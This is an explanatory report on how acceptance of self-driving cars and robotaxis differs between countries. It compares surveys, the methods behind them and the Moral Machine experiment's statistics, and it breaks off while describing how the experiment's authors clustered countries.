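# Cross-national variation in what behaviour people accept from autonomous machines

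## What it means for people to accept a machine's behaviour

People in different countries accept different behaviour from autonomous machines, mainly self-driving cars but also delivery robots and other machines that move among the public without a human operator. They give different answers when researchers ask how such a machine should act, and they treat it differently when they meet it. These differences matter to anyone who takes a machine from one country to another, and to the officials who decide whether to allow it into theirs.

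Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, spent 2026 preparing to take its driving software abroad. It developed the software on American streets, where Waymo (2026) reported more than half a million trips a week across 10 cities with no staff in the car. In Tokyo, drivers from the taxi firm Nihon Kotsu have been driving Waymo's cars since April 2025 to gather data. Waymo announced in April 2026 that the software had begun to drive in London, with trained specialists behind the wheel.

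Waymo's cars need some obvious changes to drive in Tokyo and London. Traffic in both cities keeps left, which is the first adjustment listed in Waymo's *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024). Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, told Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that sirens sound different in each city and flashing lights mean different things. British zebra crossings also work differently from American crosswalks, and Eastern Eye reported that staff had spent two months driving Waymo's cars manually around London to prepare the software for such details.

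For other settings there is no rule. When a pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out, the car can wait two seconds or ten. When a line of traffic will not let it in, it can edge forward or stay still. Waymo's engineers have found settings for these situations that work in San Francisco, and somebody now has to decide whether to keep them in Tokyo.

### Three terms

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, with no person responsible for watching the road. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a similar definition, under which a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

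A robotaxi is an autonomous vehicle that carries paying passengers. The cars that Uber and the British firm Wayve put into service in London on 3 September 2026 do not yet meet this definition, although the press calls them robotaxis. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licensed them as private hire vehicles, so a human driver must sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and take responsibility for the whole journey.

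A behavioural specification is a set of written rules and numerical settings that fix how a machine must act in each kind of situation. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described the kind they used on nuTonomy's cars. Its rules come from traffic law, ethics, common sense and local driving habits. Each rule is a score for how badly a course of events breaks it. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, for example, the score is how long the car spends above 45. One of the numerical settings is the smallest gap the car should keep from an obstacle. Censi and colleagues suggest learning this gap from local data while keeping the safety rules as the top priority. A local setting is a part of the specification, such as this gap, whose value may differ between countries.

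Not every company programs its cars with such rules. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Chan (2026), in *Self-driving taxis hit London*, that his firm trains its software on millions of hours of driving data and does not rely on programmers to anticipate every scenario. Such a car still needs a specification to be tested against, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it has learned to drive in London the way Londoners want.

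The law also uses the idea of acceptance. The British Act counts a vehicle as travelling "safely" if it does so to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is "acceptably low". A vehicle may pass this test in one location and fail it in another. The responsible minister must consult businesses, road users and road-safety groups, then draft principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Parliament then votes on these principles. The Act therefore sets a procedure for deciding what is acceptable, but doesn't settle what people in a given place will tolerate.

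### Five senses of acceptance

Researchers and companies use the one word for at least five things.

- Willingness to ride: a person would get in as a passenger, or pay to.
- Tolerance as a bystander: a pedestrian, cyclist or resident puts up with the machine in the street without having asked for it.
- Moral approval of a choice: a person judges that the machine acted rightly, for instance when it put its own passenger at more risk in order to spare a cyclist.
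- Blame after harm: a person holds the maker, the operator, the passenger or the victim responsible for a crash.
- Conduct towards the machine: people let it merge, or step out in front of it because they know it will stop, or block its way.

Most acceptance research has studied future users. Bystanders need their own questions, and Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) developed a separate questionnaire for pedestrians in *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*.

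A person can accept a machine in one sense and reject it in another. Koopman reports that in 2026 residents of Shoreditch, in east London, complained that Waymo's test cars kept reversing down their narrow street at night. Panigrahi replied that the cars had been collecting data, that the company now had enough, and that the cars were avoiding the area. Suppose one of those residents books a driverless ride to the airport as soon as she can. She accepts the car when she is riding in it but not when it reverses down her street at night. She may also walk out in front of it, confident that it will brake, and still blame the company more harshly than she would blame a cab driver if it hit someone. A survey that asked only about riding would count her as a supporter, and Waymo would not have learned from it that residents might object to the reversing.

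All five senses describe facts about people, and none settles whether a behaviour is right. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2017) argues that policymakers who look only at social acceptance can overlook ethical aspects of a risky technology, and that good governance needs both kinds of analysis. For example, a public might accept a car that passes cyclists too closely simply because few of its members cycle.

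### What people say and what they do

Stated acceptance is what people say in a survey or experiment that they would approve of or use. Revealed acceptance is what they do when the machine is there: ride, give way, exploit, complain, obstruct. (Some researchers make a related distinction with the words "acceptability", for judgements before any experience, and "acceptance", for judgements after it.)

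Waymo's announcements include examples of both stated and revealed acceptance. When its software began driving in London, the company wrote that Londoners "have told us they want to use Waymo" for nights out and trips to the airport. That is stated acceptance, but weak evidence of it, because the company has an interest in the answer and gave no figures. The half a million weekly trips in the United States are revealed acceptance and much harder to dismiss. However, that figure counts trips, so someone who rides ten times a week counts ten times, and it covers only the districts where the company chose to operate. It also doesn't measure acceptance among people on the pavement.

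The two kinds of evidence do not cover the five senses of acceptance equally. Conduct towards the machine is hard to learn about from a questionnaire, because few people will predict, or admit, that they would bully a self-driving car. Moral approval is hard to study from real events, because crashes in which a car had a real choice of victim are so rare that nearly everything known about people's judgements of them comes from imagined scenarios.

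Timing is also a problem, because someone has to set the car's behaviour before it arrives in a country, when the only revealed acceptance comes from other countries. Safety records raise the same difficulty. Waymo reports that, across 170 million driverless miles in the United States, its cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same places. In the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), members of the city's elected assembly doubted that results from American cities would hold on London's complex road network.

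### Who gives the answers

Stated acceptance is only as good as the sample behind it, and cross-national studies draw on three kinds.

The cheapest way to survey people is through a website open to anyone. The best-known study in the field, the Moral Machine, collected judgements from millions of self-selected visitors about whom a car should spare in a crash. A sample that large has almost no random error, but its size does not reduce the error that arises because the visitors differ from the rest of the population. A self-selected sample works well for comparisons among its own members. If the site assigns scenarios at random, researchers can measure how changing a scenario changes these visitors' answers. They cannot use the sample to claim that some percentage of Brazilians hold a view. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because they assume that the same sort of person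 visited the site in each country.

Online panels with quotas are the standard survey method. A survey firm keeps a list of people who answer questionnaires for a reward, and it recruits from the list until the sample matches the population on a few traits such as age and sex. *Profiling the Enthusiastic, Neutral, and Sceptical Users of Conditionally Automated Cars* (Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues, 2022) used this method to survey 18,631 people in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves in limited conditions and may ask the driver to take over. Panels allow reasonable comparisons between groups, but the sample is matched only on the quota traits, and people who join online panels are probably more at ease with technology than other people. The study also excluded people who almost never drive. That removes a minority of people in Finland but most of the population in India, so the Indian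 answers come from an unusually well-off group.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Of the three designs, only this one justifies a margin of error in the textbook sense, which is about three percentage points either way with 1,000 respondents and evenly split opinion. Refusals to take part weaken even this design, and its cost usually limits researchers to a handful of short questions. It is still the best of the three for estimating what share of a country would ride.

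### National averages and individual people

Nordhoff and colleagues sorted people into enthusiasts, neutrals and sceptics by averaging each person's answers to two questions: whether they intended to use an automated car and whether they planned to buy one. Enthusiasts made up 84% of the Indian sample, 23% of the Swedish, 18% of the German and 13% of the Finnish.

Sweden's lead over Germany tells us very little about how a particular Swede compares with a particular German. Sceptics made up 29% of the Swedish sample and 30% of the German one, and neutrals made up 48% and 52%. If one Swede and one German are drawn at random, the Swede falls in the more favourable group in about 33% of pairs, the German does in about 29%, and both fall in the same group in the other 38%. Nationality is much more informative for India and Finland, which are at opposite ends of the range. The Indian is more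 favourable in about 78% of pairs and the Finn in fewer than 4%, but most pairs of countries are far closer together. Some of the gap between countries may also come from differences in how people use answer scales (response style), or from questions that do not measure the same thing in every country (a failure of measurement invariance).

The spread of attitudes within a country matters in practice because the people who ride in an autonomous car and the people who share the road with it may view it differently. If the survey is any guide, a robotaxi's first passengers in Helsinki would come from the 13% who are enthusiasts, but it would drive past the 40% who are sceptics every day. A pattern found in one country also may not hold in another. Men were more often enthusiasts than women in most of the 17 countries, but the reverse was true in China, India and Turkey.

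### Causes other than culture

Two countries can differ for at least six reasons besides culture, meaning shared values and habits.

The most obvious difference is legal. Steven McNamara, who speaks for London's black-cab drivers, told Chan that it is "virtually impossible" to drive in the city without somebody walking in front of you. Crossing the road away from a marked crossing is not an offence in Britain, but many American states restrict it. Londoners who step out in front of a robotaxi may therefore be used to different rules rather than bolder than Californians. McNamara also points out that London's streets are tangled, while San Francisco and Phoenix have grids. His members stand to lose fares to robotaxis, but he is right about the streets. A driving style that seems polite on a wide avenue can block a street barely wide enough for two cars.

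A self-driving car with a given level of safety is a larger improvement in countries where human drivers kill many people, so people there could reasonably tolerate worse behaviour from it.

The role of income is harder to interpret. People in poorer countries seem keener in the figures of Nordhoff and colleagues, where enthusiasm is highest in India, Turkey and Indonesia and lowest in Sweden, Germany and Finland, although the paper's own summary sentence reverses this pattern. The paper also cites work by Moody and colleagues, who found that people in richer countries are more likely to have heard of automated cars. But the enthusiasts among Nordhoff and colleagues' respondents were better informed, which counts against the idea that knowing about the cars puts people off.

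People may have heard of a technology without having encountered it. Several American and Chinese cities had fully driverless services by October 2026, but no European city did, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee. A San Francisco resident can therefore answer a survey from experience, while a Londoner has to imagine using such a service. People without that experience rely on news coverage, and the kind of coverage seems to matter. Nordhoff and colleagues cite one study in which social media raised people's sense of the risks, and another in which traditional media increased trust and social media reduced it. Survey dates also matter, because the Finns answered in spring 2019 and the Indians in spring 2020, after another year of news.

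These causes are hard to separate because they occur together. Rich countries tend to have both safer roads and earlier contact with new technology, and an analyst comparing 17 countries has only 17 data points with which to separate six explanations from culture. The effort is worthwhile because some causes last longer than others. A difference that comes from unfamiliarity may fade within a year or two of a launch, while one that comes from the street plan will remain after the car has been replaced.

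The next sections present the evidence in the order someone adapting a machine would need it: willingness to ride, moral trade-offs, acceptable risk, giving way, blame, and the record of cities where robotaxis already operate. Later sections cover the decisions about which differences a machine should follow, how to write them into a specification and test it, and whether one specification can serve every country.

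## Asking people whether they would ride

A company considering launching robotaxis in a new country can start by asking people there whether they would ride in one. Such surveys are cheap, and researchers have asked some version of the question in more than a hundred countries. However, their country rankings contradict one another. Indonesians are among the keenest respondents in one large survey and among the most reluctant in another.

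### The World Risk Poll

The best sample of answers comes from the *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) by Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The polling firm Gallup interviewed 125,911 people for it in 121 countries and territories. Interviewers asked people to suppose that computers could drive cars within a few years, then asked whether they would "feel safe being driven in a car without a human driver". Worldwide, 27% said yes, 65% said no, and 8% did not know or would not answer. In every country, more people said no than yes.

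Denmark had the largest share of yes answers, at 45%, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan at 44%, Italy at 43%, and Spain and Kyrgyzstan at 41%. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe*, 88% of people in the Philippines answered no, as did 87% in Gabon and 86% in Zambia, Paraguay and Indonesia. Hubbard, writing for *CAR* magazine, ranked countries by their yes answers, which puts Indonesia last at 8.4%, followed by Zambia at 11.2% and Gabon at 11.3%. The Philippines is not in the bottom three on this measure because almost everyone there chose yes or no, while 5 or 6% of Indonesians chose neither. The order therefore depends on how the analyst treats people who don't know, even with a yes-or-no question.

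The sampling is much better than in most research on this subject. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes Gallup's usual procedure. In most countries an interviewer starts at a preselected address, keeps turning right and tries every third household, and a computer then picks one resident aged 15 or over at random. In richer regions Gallup mostly interviews people by phone. A typical national sample is about 1,000 people. The Danish sample was also that size, according to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* sheet for Denmark (2024).

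With two samples of 1,000 and shares near 45%, a gap of less than about 4.4 percentage points, such as Denmark's four-point lead over Kyrgyzstan, could easily be chance. The threshold is higher for face-to-face samples, because Gallup takes eight or ten interviews from each neighbourhood and neighbours tend to resemble one another. The poll clearly shows a difference between Denmark and Indonesia, but it can't show that Danes are more confident than Italians.

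Among people with post-secondary education, 35% would feel safe, compared with 28% of those with secondary education and 25% of those with primary education or less. Internet access matters more than schooling. Among people with primary education or less, 31% of those with internet access would feel safe, compared with 21% of those without it. Among people with post-secondary education but no internet access, the figure is 26%, which is lower than for the least-educated internet users.

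Among people who were very worried about traffic accidents, 24% would feel safe in a driverless car, compared with 30% of people who were not worried. People who are afraid of crashing may be afraid of it in any car, even one whose makers promise fewer crashes. The comparison does not adjust for sex, income or education.

According to its *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025), the foundation asked the question in 2021 but not in 2023 or 2025. The best global figures are therefore five years old and date from a time when hardly anyone had seen a robotaxi.

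### Drivers in eight countries

A newer survey from Hi-Drive, a European research project on automated driving, covers fewer countries but asks more about each respondent. *Cross-country differences in willingness to use conditionally automated driving systems* (Öztürk, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 7,896 licensed drivers in online panels. The car in the questionnaire lets the driver look away from the road but may prompt them to take over, so using it requires less trust than riding in a driverless taxi. Respondents rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that they would use such a system if their car had it, that their next car would have one if available, and that they would use it on everyday trips.

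| Country | Willingness to use (1–5) | Technology affinity (1–5) | Own driving skill (1–5) | Stressfulness of traffic (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.29 | 4.06 | 3.94 | 3.24 |
| Japan | 3.54 | 2.94 | 3.03 | 2.90 |
| Poland | 3.51 | 3.43 | 3.76 | 3.12 |
| Greece | 3.47 | 3.49 | 3.87 | 3.60 |
| Sweden | 3.09 | 3.07 | 3.76 | 2.79 |
| Germany | 2.98 | 3.21 | 3.58 | 2.97 |
| United States | 2.85 | 3.15 | 3.79 | 3.10 |
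| United Kingdom | 2.82 | 3.04 | 3.80 | 2.96 |

Technology affinity, meaning a liking for trying new devices early, had the strongest link with willingness in all eight countries. Each extra point of affinity was associated with about 0.46 points more willingness. Chinese drivers scored 1.02 points higher than British drivers on affinity, which would account for about 0.47 points, or roughly a third, of the 1.47-point gap in willingness between them. Affinity does not explain the result in Japan, where drivers reported the least affinity but the second-highest willingness.

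Once Öztürk and colleagues took account of the other factors, drivers' ratings of their own skill in difficult conditions were clearly linked to willingness only in the United States. They also measured how people perceive the traffic around them, which they call traffic climate. Across the whole sample, drivers were more willing if they found traffic stressful or thought the road system worked well, and less willing if they thought it demanded a lot of alertness. In each country, self-rated skill and traffic climate together explained only about another 1 to 3% of the variation between people.

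The finding on stress and the World Risk Poll's finding on fear seem to conflict because the two surveys asked different people about different things. A stressful commute gives drivers a reason to want a self-driving car, but many of the people Gallup interviewed don't drive, so they have no driving stress to escape. Country averages show another pattern. Öztürk and colleagues cite an analysis of 17 countries in which intentions to use automated cars were stronger where road deaths were higher.

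Differences between countries accounted for about 14% of the variation in willingness to ride, after adjustment for age and gender. After the other predictors were added to the model, about a tenth of the remaining variation was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

### Why the rankings disagree

Indonesia had one of the three most enthusiastic samples in the 17-country survey by Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues, but the smallest share of yes answers in the World Risk Poll. Sweden was among the least enthusiastic of the 17 countries and in the lower half of the Hi-Drive ranking, but came seventh of 121 in the World Risk Poll.

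Part of the explanation is that the 17-country survey reached only drivers on online panels, who are a narrower slice of the population in Indonesia than in Sweden. In the World Risk Poll, people with internet access were about ten percentage points more likely to feel safe. Only 31% of people in Southern Asia had been online in the previous month, compared with 89% in high-income countries. As a rough estimate, a survey confined to internet users would therefore overstate the yes answers by about seven points in Southern Asia and one point in high-income countries. Seven points wouldn't move a country from the bottom of the ranking to the top, but drivers on survey panels are also likely to be richer and better educated than the rest of the population.

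The same problem affects the common belief that people in poorer countries are keener on driverless vehicles. In *Acceptance of Driverless Vehicles*, Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues (2018) surveyed 7,755 people from 116 countries about driverless shuttles. They recruited them through a website for small paid jobs, offered €0.20 each, and asked 94 questions in English. Acceptance was lower in richer countries, with a rank correlation of −0.48 across the 43 countries that supplied at least 25 respondents. But people who fill in English questionnaires online for money are less typical of Zambia than of Britain. In the World Risk Poll, none of the five most reluctant countries is rich. Richer countries aren't consistently more willing either, since Afghanistan, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal rank near the top along with Denmark and the Emirates. A company should not assume that people in poorer countries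 will be keener.

Small convenience samples can also hide differences. *A Comparative Study on the Acceptance of Autonomous Driving Technology* (2025) collected 307 answers from China and 307 from Europe, online and by asking respondents to pass the questionnaire on. Four-fifths of each group were men. The abstract describes strong willingness in China and caution in Europe, but average intention was 3.31 out of 5 in China and 3.24 in Europe. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap twice as large. In Hi-Drive, China scored well above all five European countries. The simplest explanation for the two studies' different results is that the smaller one reached similar young men in both places.

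Even within one country, answers depend on how the question is worded. Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) asked Americans in July how likely they would be to try a self-driving taxi service such as Waymo, and 56% answered "not very likely" or "not likely at all". Pew Research Center (2026) asked in February how comfortable people would be riding in a driverless car. 71% chose one of the two negative answers, and 23% were at least somewhat comfortable. Owning a driverless car is a bigger step than riding in one, and UPI's *Gallup: Most Americans not ready to own, lease driverless cars* reported in April 2026 that about 19% would own or lease one. When YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) offered a choice between a driverless car and one driven by an average person, 11% chose the driverless car and 61% the person.

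Marist's 56% and Pew's 71% are as far apart as Denmark and Britain in the World Risk Poll, where 31% of Britons would feel safe. Chinese answers vary even more. The China–Europe study cites 2021 figures from the research firm J.D. Power, in which 78% of Chinese consumers trusted autonomous driving completely or thought they might, but only 9% accepted robotaxis that fully replace the human driver.

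Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019), in *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed 58 earlier surveys and found that researchers had not agreed on a name for the technology. Some asked about "driverless" cars and others about "autonomous", "automated" or "self-driving" cars, and respondents may picture different machines depending on the word. Explaining the technology first can also bias the answers. One team showed respondents a promotional video from Google. Nordhoff and de Winter's team used text and photographs to describe an electric shuttle waiting outside the station, and respondents' average agreement that a ride would be enjoyable was 4.90 out of 6.

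Tennant and colleagues gave most weight to the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys of 2015 and 2017, each of which used face-to-face interviews with probability samples totalling about 28,000 people. In both surveys, more respondents were negative than positive. The team then ran its own survey of 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries, which asked about driving alongside autonomous vehicles as well as riding in them. People who enjoyed driving were less favourable, as were those more sociable towards other road users.

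These questions are hypothetical for nearly everyone who answers them, even in a country with robotaxis. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that more than nine in ten Americans had never ridden in one. The TBD National Center, a transport research centre at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 Americans and found that those who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding in one alone. Some of that gap must exist because people who are already comfortable are more likely to book rides. But Tennant and colleagues cite studies in which people adapted to new technology quickly and in ways they were unlikely to have predicted. A survey taken before launch is therefore a better guide to people's attitudes in the first month of service than in the third year.

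### Habits of answering

Two people with the same opinion may answer a survey question differently. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of content, some prefer the ends of the scale, and some stay near the middle. When one of these habits is more common in one country than another, a difference in response style can be mistaken for a difference in opinion.

Some of the Hi-Drive results may reflect national differences in how people use rating scales. Japanese drivers gave the lowest average of the eight countries for technology affinity, driving skill and the alertness that traffic demands, and the second-lowest on the other two traffic scales. Chinese drivers rated their traffic as the best functioning of the eight and also as the second most stressful. Chinese traffic may be both, but a tendency to agree with most statements would produce the same result. If Japanese drivers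 avoid high marks and Chinese drivers favour them, the true gap in willingness between the two countries is smaller than the reported 0.75 points. Agreement habits would also exaggerate the link between affinity and willingness, because people answer both scales by rating how far they agree with favourable statements.

A survey can include a check for this by asking people to rate things that have nothing to do with cars. Suppose people in country A give an average of 4.6 out of 6 to the statement "I would ride in a driverless taxi", and people in country B give 3.9. The same respondents also rate e-readers, electric toothbrushes and video doorbells, and the averages are 4.5 in A and 4.0 in B. Then:

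$(4.6 - 3.9) - (4.5 - 4.0) = 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$

Only 0.2 of the original 0.7 is specific to driverless taxis.

This subtraction assumes that the whole 0.5 comes from a habit of agreeing. Some of it may be real enthusiasm for gadgets, which would also help sell rides. If only half of it is habit, the remaining difference is 0.45. A company forecasting demand might reasonably keep the enthusiasm in, while a researcher asking whether country A has a special attitude to driverless cars should take it out. Negatively worded statements help separate enthusiasm from habit, because an enthusiast rejects "I would avoid new devices" and someone who agrees out of habit accepts it.

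Measuring the smaller difference also requires a larger sample. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.3 points and the two kinds of rating correlate at 0.4, surveying 1,000 people in each country gives the remaining 0.2-point difference a margin of error of about 0.12 points. With 300 people in each, the margin is about 0.23 points, so the true difference could be zero.

### Measurement invariance

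Even without such habits, a statement can mean different things in different places. One Hi-Drive statement, for example, is about the next car a person will buy, lease or rent. In a city where few people expect to do any of these, someone who would happily use an automated car may still give the statement a low score.

Statisticians describe the answer $x$ to a statement as

$x = \tau + \lambda w + \varepsilon$

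where $w$ is the person's real willingness, $\lambda$ (the loading) is how strongly the answer rises with willingness, $\tau$ (the intercept) is the answer to expect from a person whose willingness is zero on the chosen scale, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. A questionnaire has measurement invariance to the extent that these quantities are the same in each country. There are three main levels.

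- Configural invariance: the same statements belong together in each country. Researchers can then say that they are measuring a similar idea, but cannot compare the numbers.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are equal as well. Researchers can now compare relationships, for instance whether willingness rises more steeply with technology affinity in China than in Greece.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are also equal. Only at this level can researchers compare averages. If the intercepts are 0.4 higher in one country, its average will be 0.4 higher even when people in both countries are equally willing.

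To test for invariance, researchers fit the model separately in each country, then force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts, and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse. If people in one country add half a point to their rating of every statement, and the statements have similar loadings, the result looks exactly like greater willingness and the questionnaire still passes. Researchers therefore still need the toothbrush items to detect this kind of difference.

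Öztürk and colleagues tested their traffic scale for invariance across the eight countries, but they report no such test for willingness. They report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the three statements correlate. It is 0.90 or higher in seven countries but only 0.54 in China, where most answers are near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to correlate. China's lead over Britain is probably too large to come only from differences in measurement. The order of Japan, Poland and Greece means very little because their scores are within 0.07 points of one another.

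### What a designer can use

A company running its own survey should describe one exact ride, such as a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, on local streets, at the usual fare. It should ask the same question at the same time in a country where it already operates, so that it can compare the answers with actual bookings. It should also test whether people understand the translated questions. Before its 2025 poll, Gallup interviewed 90 people in eight countries to see whether they understood its proposed new questions as intended.

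The survey should also ask about walking near the car. In YouGov's other *Driverless Cars* survey, 25% of Americans would feel safe as passengers in a driverless car and 23% as pedestrians in a city that has them. By comparison, 80% would feel safe as passengers in a car with a human driver and 64% as pedestrians in a city without driverless cars.

A company can use such a survey to learn where to expect reluctance, and from whom. It should plan for a slower start in Manila than in Copenhagen, based on the World Risk Poll's figures, with more demonstrations and perhaps an attendant in the car for longer. In Afghanistan, 54% of men but only 34% of women would feel safe, so a launch plan based on the national figure of 44% would suit neither group. The Hi-Drive results suggest that the first customers in Britain, Germany, Sweden and the United States will more often be young and male, while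 neither age nor gender made a clear difference in Greece and China.

Asking people whether they would ride does not help an engineer decide how the car should drive. One person in Manila might feel unsafe in the car because they expect it to brake too late, and another because they expect it to freeze in the middle of a junction as buses approach. More cautious driving would reassure the first person but make things worse for the second. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask how safe the car must be and what driving style people prefer.

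## Asking whom a car should spare: the Moral Machine experiment

The largest study of people's views on what an autonomous vehicle should do covers one extreme situation, in which the vehicle is certain to kill somebody and the only choice is whom it kills. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.6 million such choices from 233 countries and territories. They sorted 130 of the countries into three groups, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern.

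### The website

The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Awad and Dsouza write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the team modelled it on online personality quizzes and built it to encourage sharing. It crashed within half an hour. Visitors then came in waves as the site reached the front page of Reddit, popular video presenters played it on camera, and it spread on Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK. A country's sample therefore depends partly on which wave reached it.

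Each visitor saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred, and the site offered no third choice. Most of the information was in the pictures, but a button opened a written description.

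The software identified each visitor's country from their internet address, so it counted a Brazilian living in Lisbon as Portuguese. The site began in English and had added nine other languages by March 2017. After finishing a session, 492,921 visitors filled in an optional questionnaire about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion.

### Building a dilemma

Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six features of the potential victims, with two dilemmas each: human or pet, many or few, young or old, female or male, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The software generated the thirteenth at random from the full set of 20 characters, which also included a criminal, a pregnant woman and a baby in a pushchair.

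To build an age dilemma, the software drew between one and five pairs from a list of six: boy and man, girl and woman, man and elderly man, woman and elderly woman, boy and elderly man, girl and elderly woman. It put the younger member of each pair in one group and the older member in the other, so the groups matched in size and sex and differed only in age. "Young" in the results means "younger", since some of these dilemmas set younger adults against elderly people and contained no children.

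The other features worked similarly. For number, both groups had the same characters, except that one had up to four more. For status, the published analysis compares executives with homeless people.

The software then varied three features of the situation at random:

- which group would die if the car stayed on course (two possibilities)
- whether both groups were pedestrians or one of them was in the car (three)
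- whether a group was crossing legally, crossing illegally or crossing where there was no signal (three).

That makes 18 versions of each line-up of characters. With 1,421,927 possible line-ups, there were about 26 million dilemmas, excluding the fully random ones.

Because of this random variation, younger groups were in the car, crossing on a red signal or in the path of a swerve about as often as older groups, so these circumstances cannot explain why visitors spared the young more often. Passengers cannot jaywalk, so Awad and colleagues compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without signals. They measured the effect of crossing legally only where one group of pedestrians had a green signal and the other a red one.

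### The average marginal component effect

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures how much one feature changes the probability that visitors spare a group, averaged over everything else in the scenario. For age it is

$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \sum_{c} p(c)\,\big[P(\text{spare} \mid \text{younger}, c) - P(\text{spare} \mid \text{older}, c)\big]$

where $c$ is one combination of the other features, such as "both groups on foot, no signal, the car must swerve to save them", and $p(c)$ is the weight given to that combination.

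Worldwide, the AMCE for age was 0.49. Every age dilemma has a younger group and an older one, and visitors spare exactly one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and differ by 0.49:

$P(\text{spare younger}) = \frac{1 + 0.49}{2} = 0.745$

Visitors spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these dilemmas and the older group in 25.5%.

A value of 0.49 would result if 49% of visitors always saved the younger group and the rest tossed a coin, or if 74.5% always saved the younger group and the rest always saved the older one. It therefore does not show that 49% of people prefer to save the young.

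The AMCE also depends on which groups the software pairs. If half of the younger groups had faced other younger groups, and half of the older groups other older groups, visitors would have spared exactly half of the groups in those dilemmas. Both probabilities would have moved halfway to 50%, and the AMCE would have fallen to about 0.25 without any change in opinion. Awad and colleagues point out that adding such dilemmas would halve five of the nine effects, increase three and leave the effect of the number of characters unchanged. Small differences between the nine AMCEs therefore do not mean much.

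### The worldwide order

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the nine worldwide AMCEs. The table also gives the split each would produce in balanced pairs and the approximate range of the separate figures for the 130 countries.

| Preference | Worldwide AMCE | Split in balanced pairs | Approximate range across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79 to 21 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
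| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5 to 24.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5 to 25.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 67.5 to 32.5 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 67.5 to 32.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58 to 42 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56 to 44 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55 to 45 | 0 to 0.2 |
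| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53 to 47 | 0 to 0.09 |

Researchers still use these figures as a benchmark. For instance, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far language models' answers are from them.

The worldwide results pool everyone who visited the site, so countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Germany and France, count for more. About 70% of those who answered the questionnaire were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. However, none of the six personal traits in the questionnaire reversed a preference. For example, men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, but they still spared them more often than male ones.

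The fully random dilemmas allow a comparison of single characters. Visitors spared the baby most often, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an ordinary adult, and they spared a criminal less often than a dog.

### Sorting 130 countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine AMCEs separately for every country with at least 100 respondents. These samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people.

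They first put the nine preferences on a common scale. For each preference they took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 130 country figures and turned each country's AMCE $x$ into a standardised score:

$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$

A score of 0 means that the country is average among the 130, and a score of −1 means that it is one standard deviation below average. Each country now has nine scores, which place it at a point in a nine-dimensional space. The Euclidean distance between countries $i$ and $j$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between their points:

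$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (z_{ik} - z_{jk})^2}$

The team then grouped the countries by Ward's method. It begins with 130 clusters of one country each and merges two clusters at a time. At each step it chooses the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between countries and the centres of their clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ countries and centres $\bar z_A$ and $\bar z_B$, merging adds

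$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert \bar z_A - \bar z_B \rVert^2$

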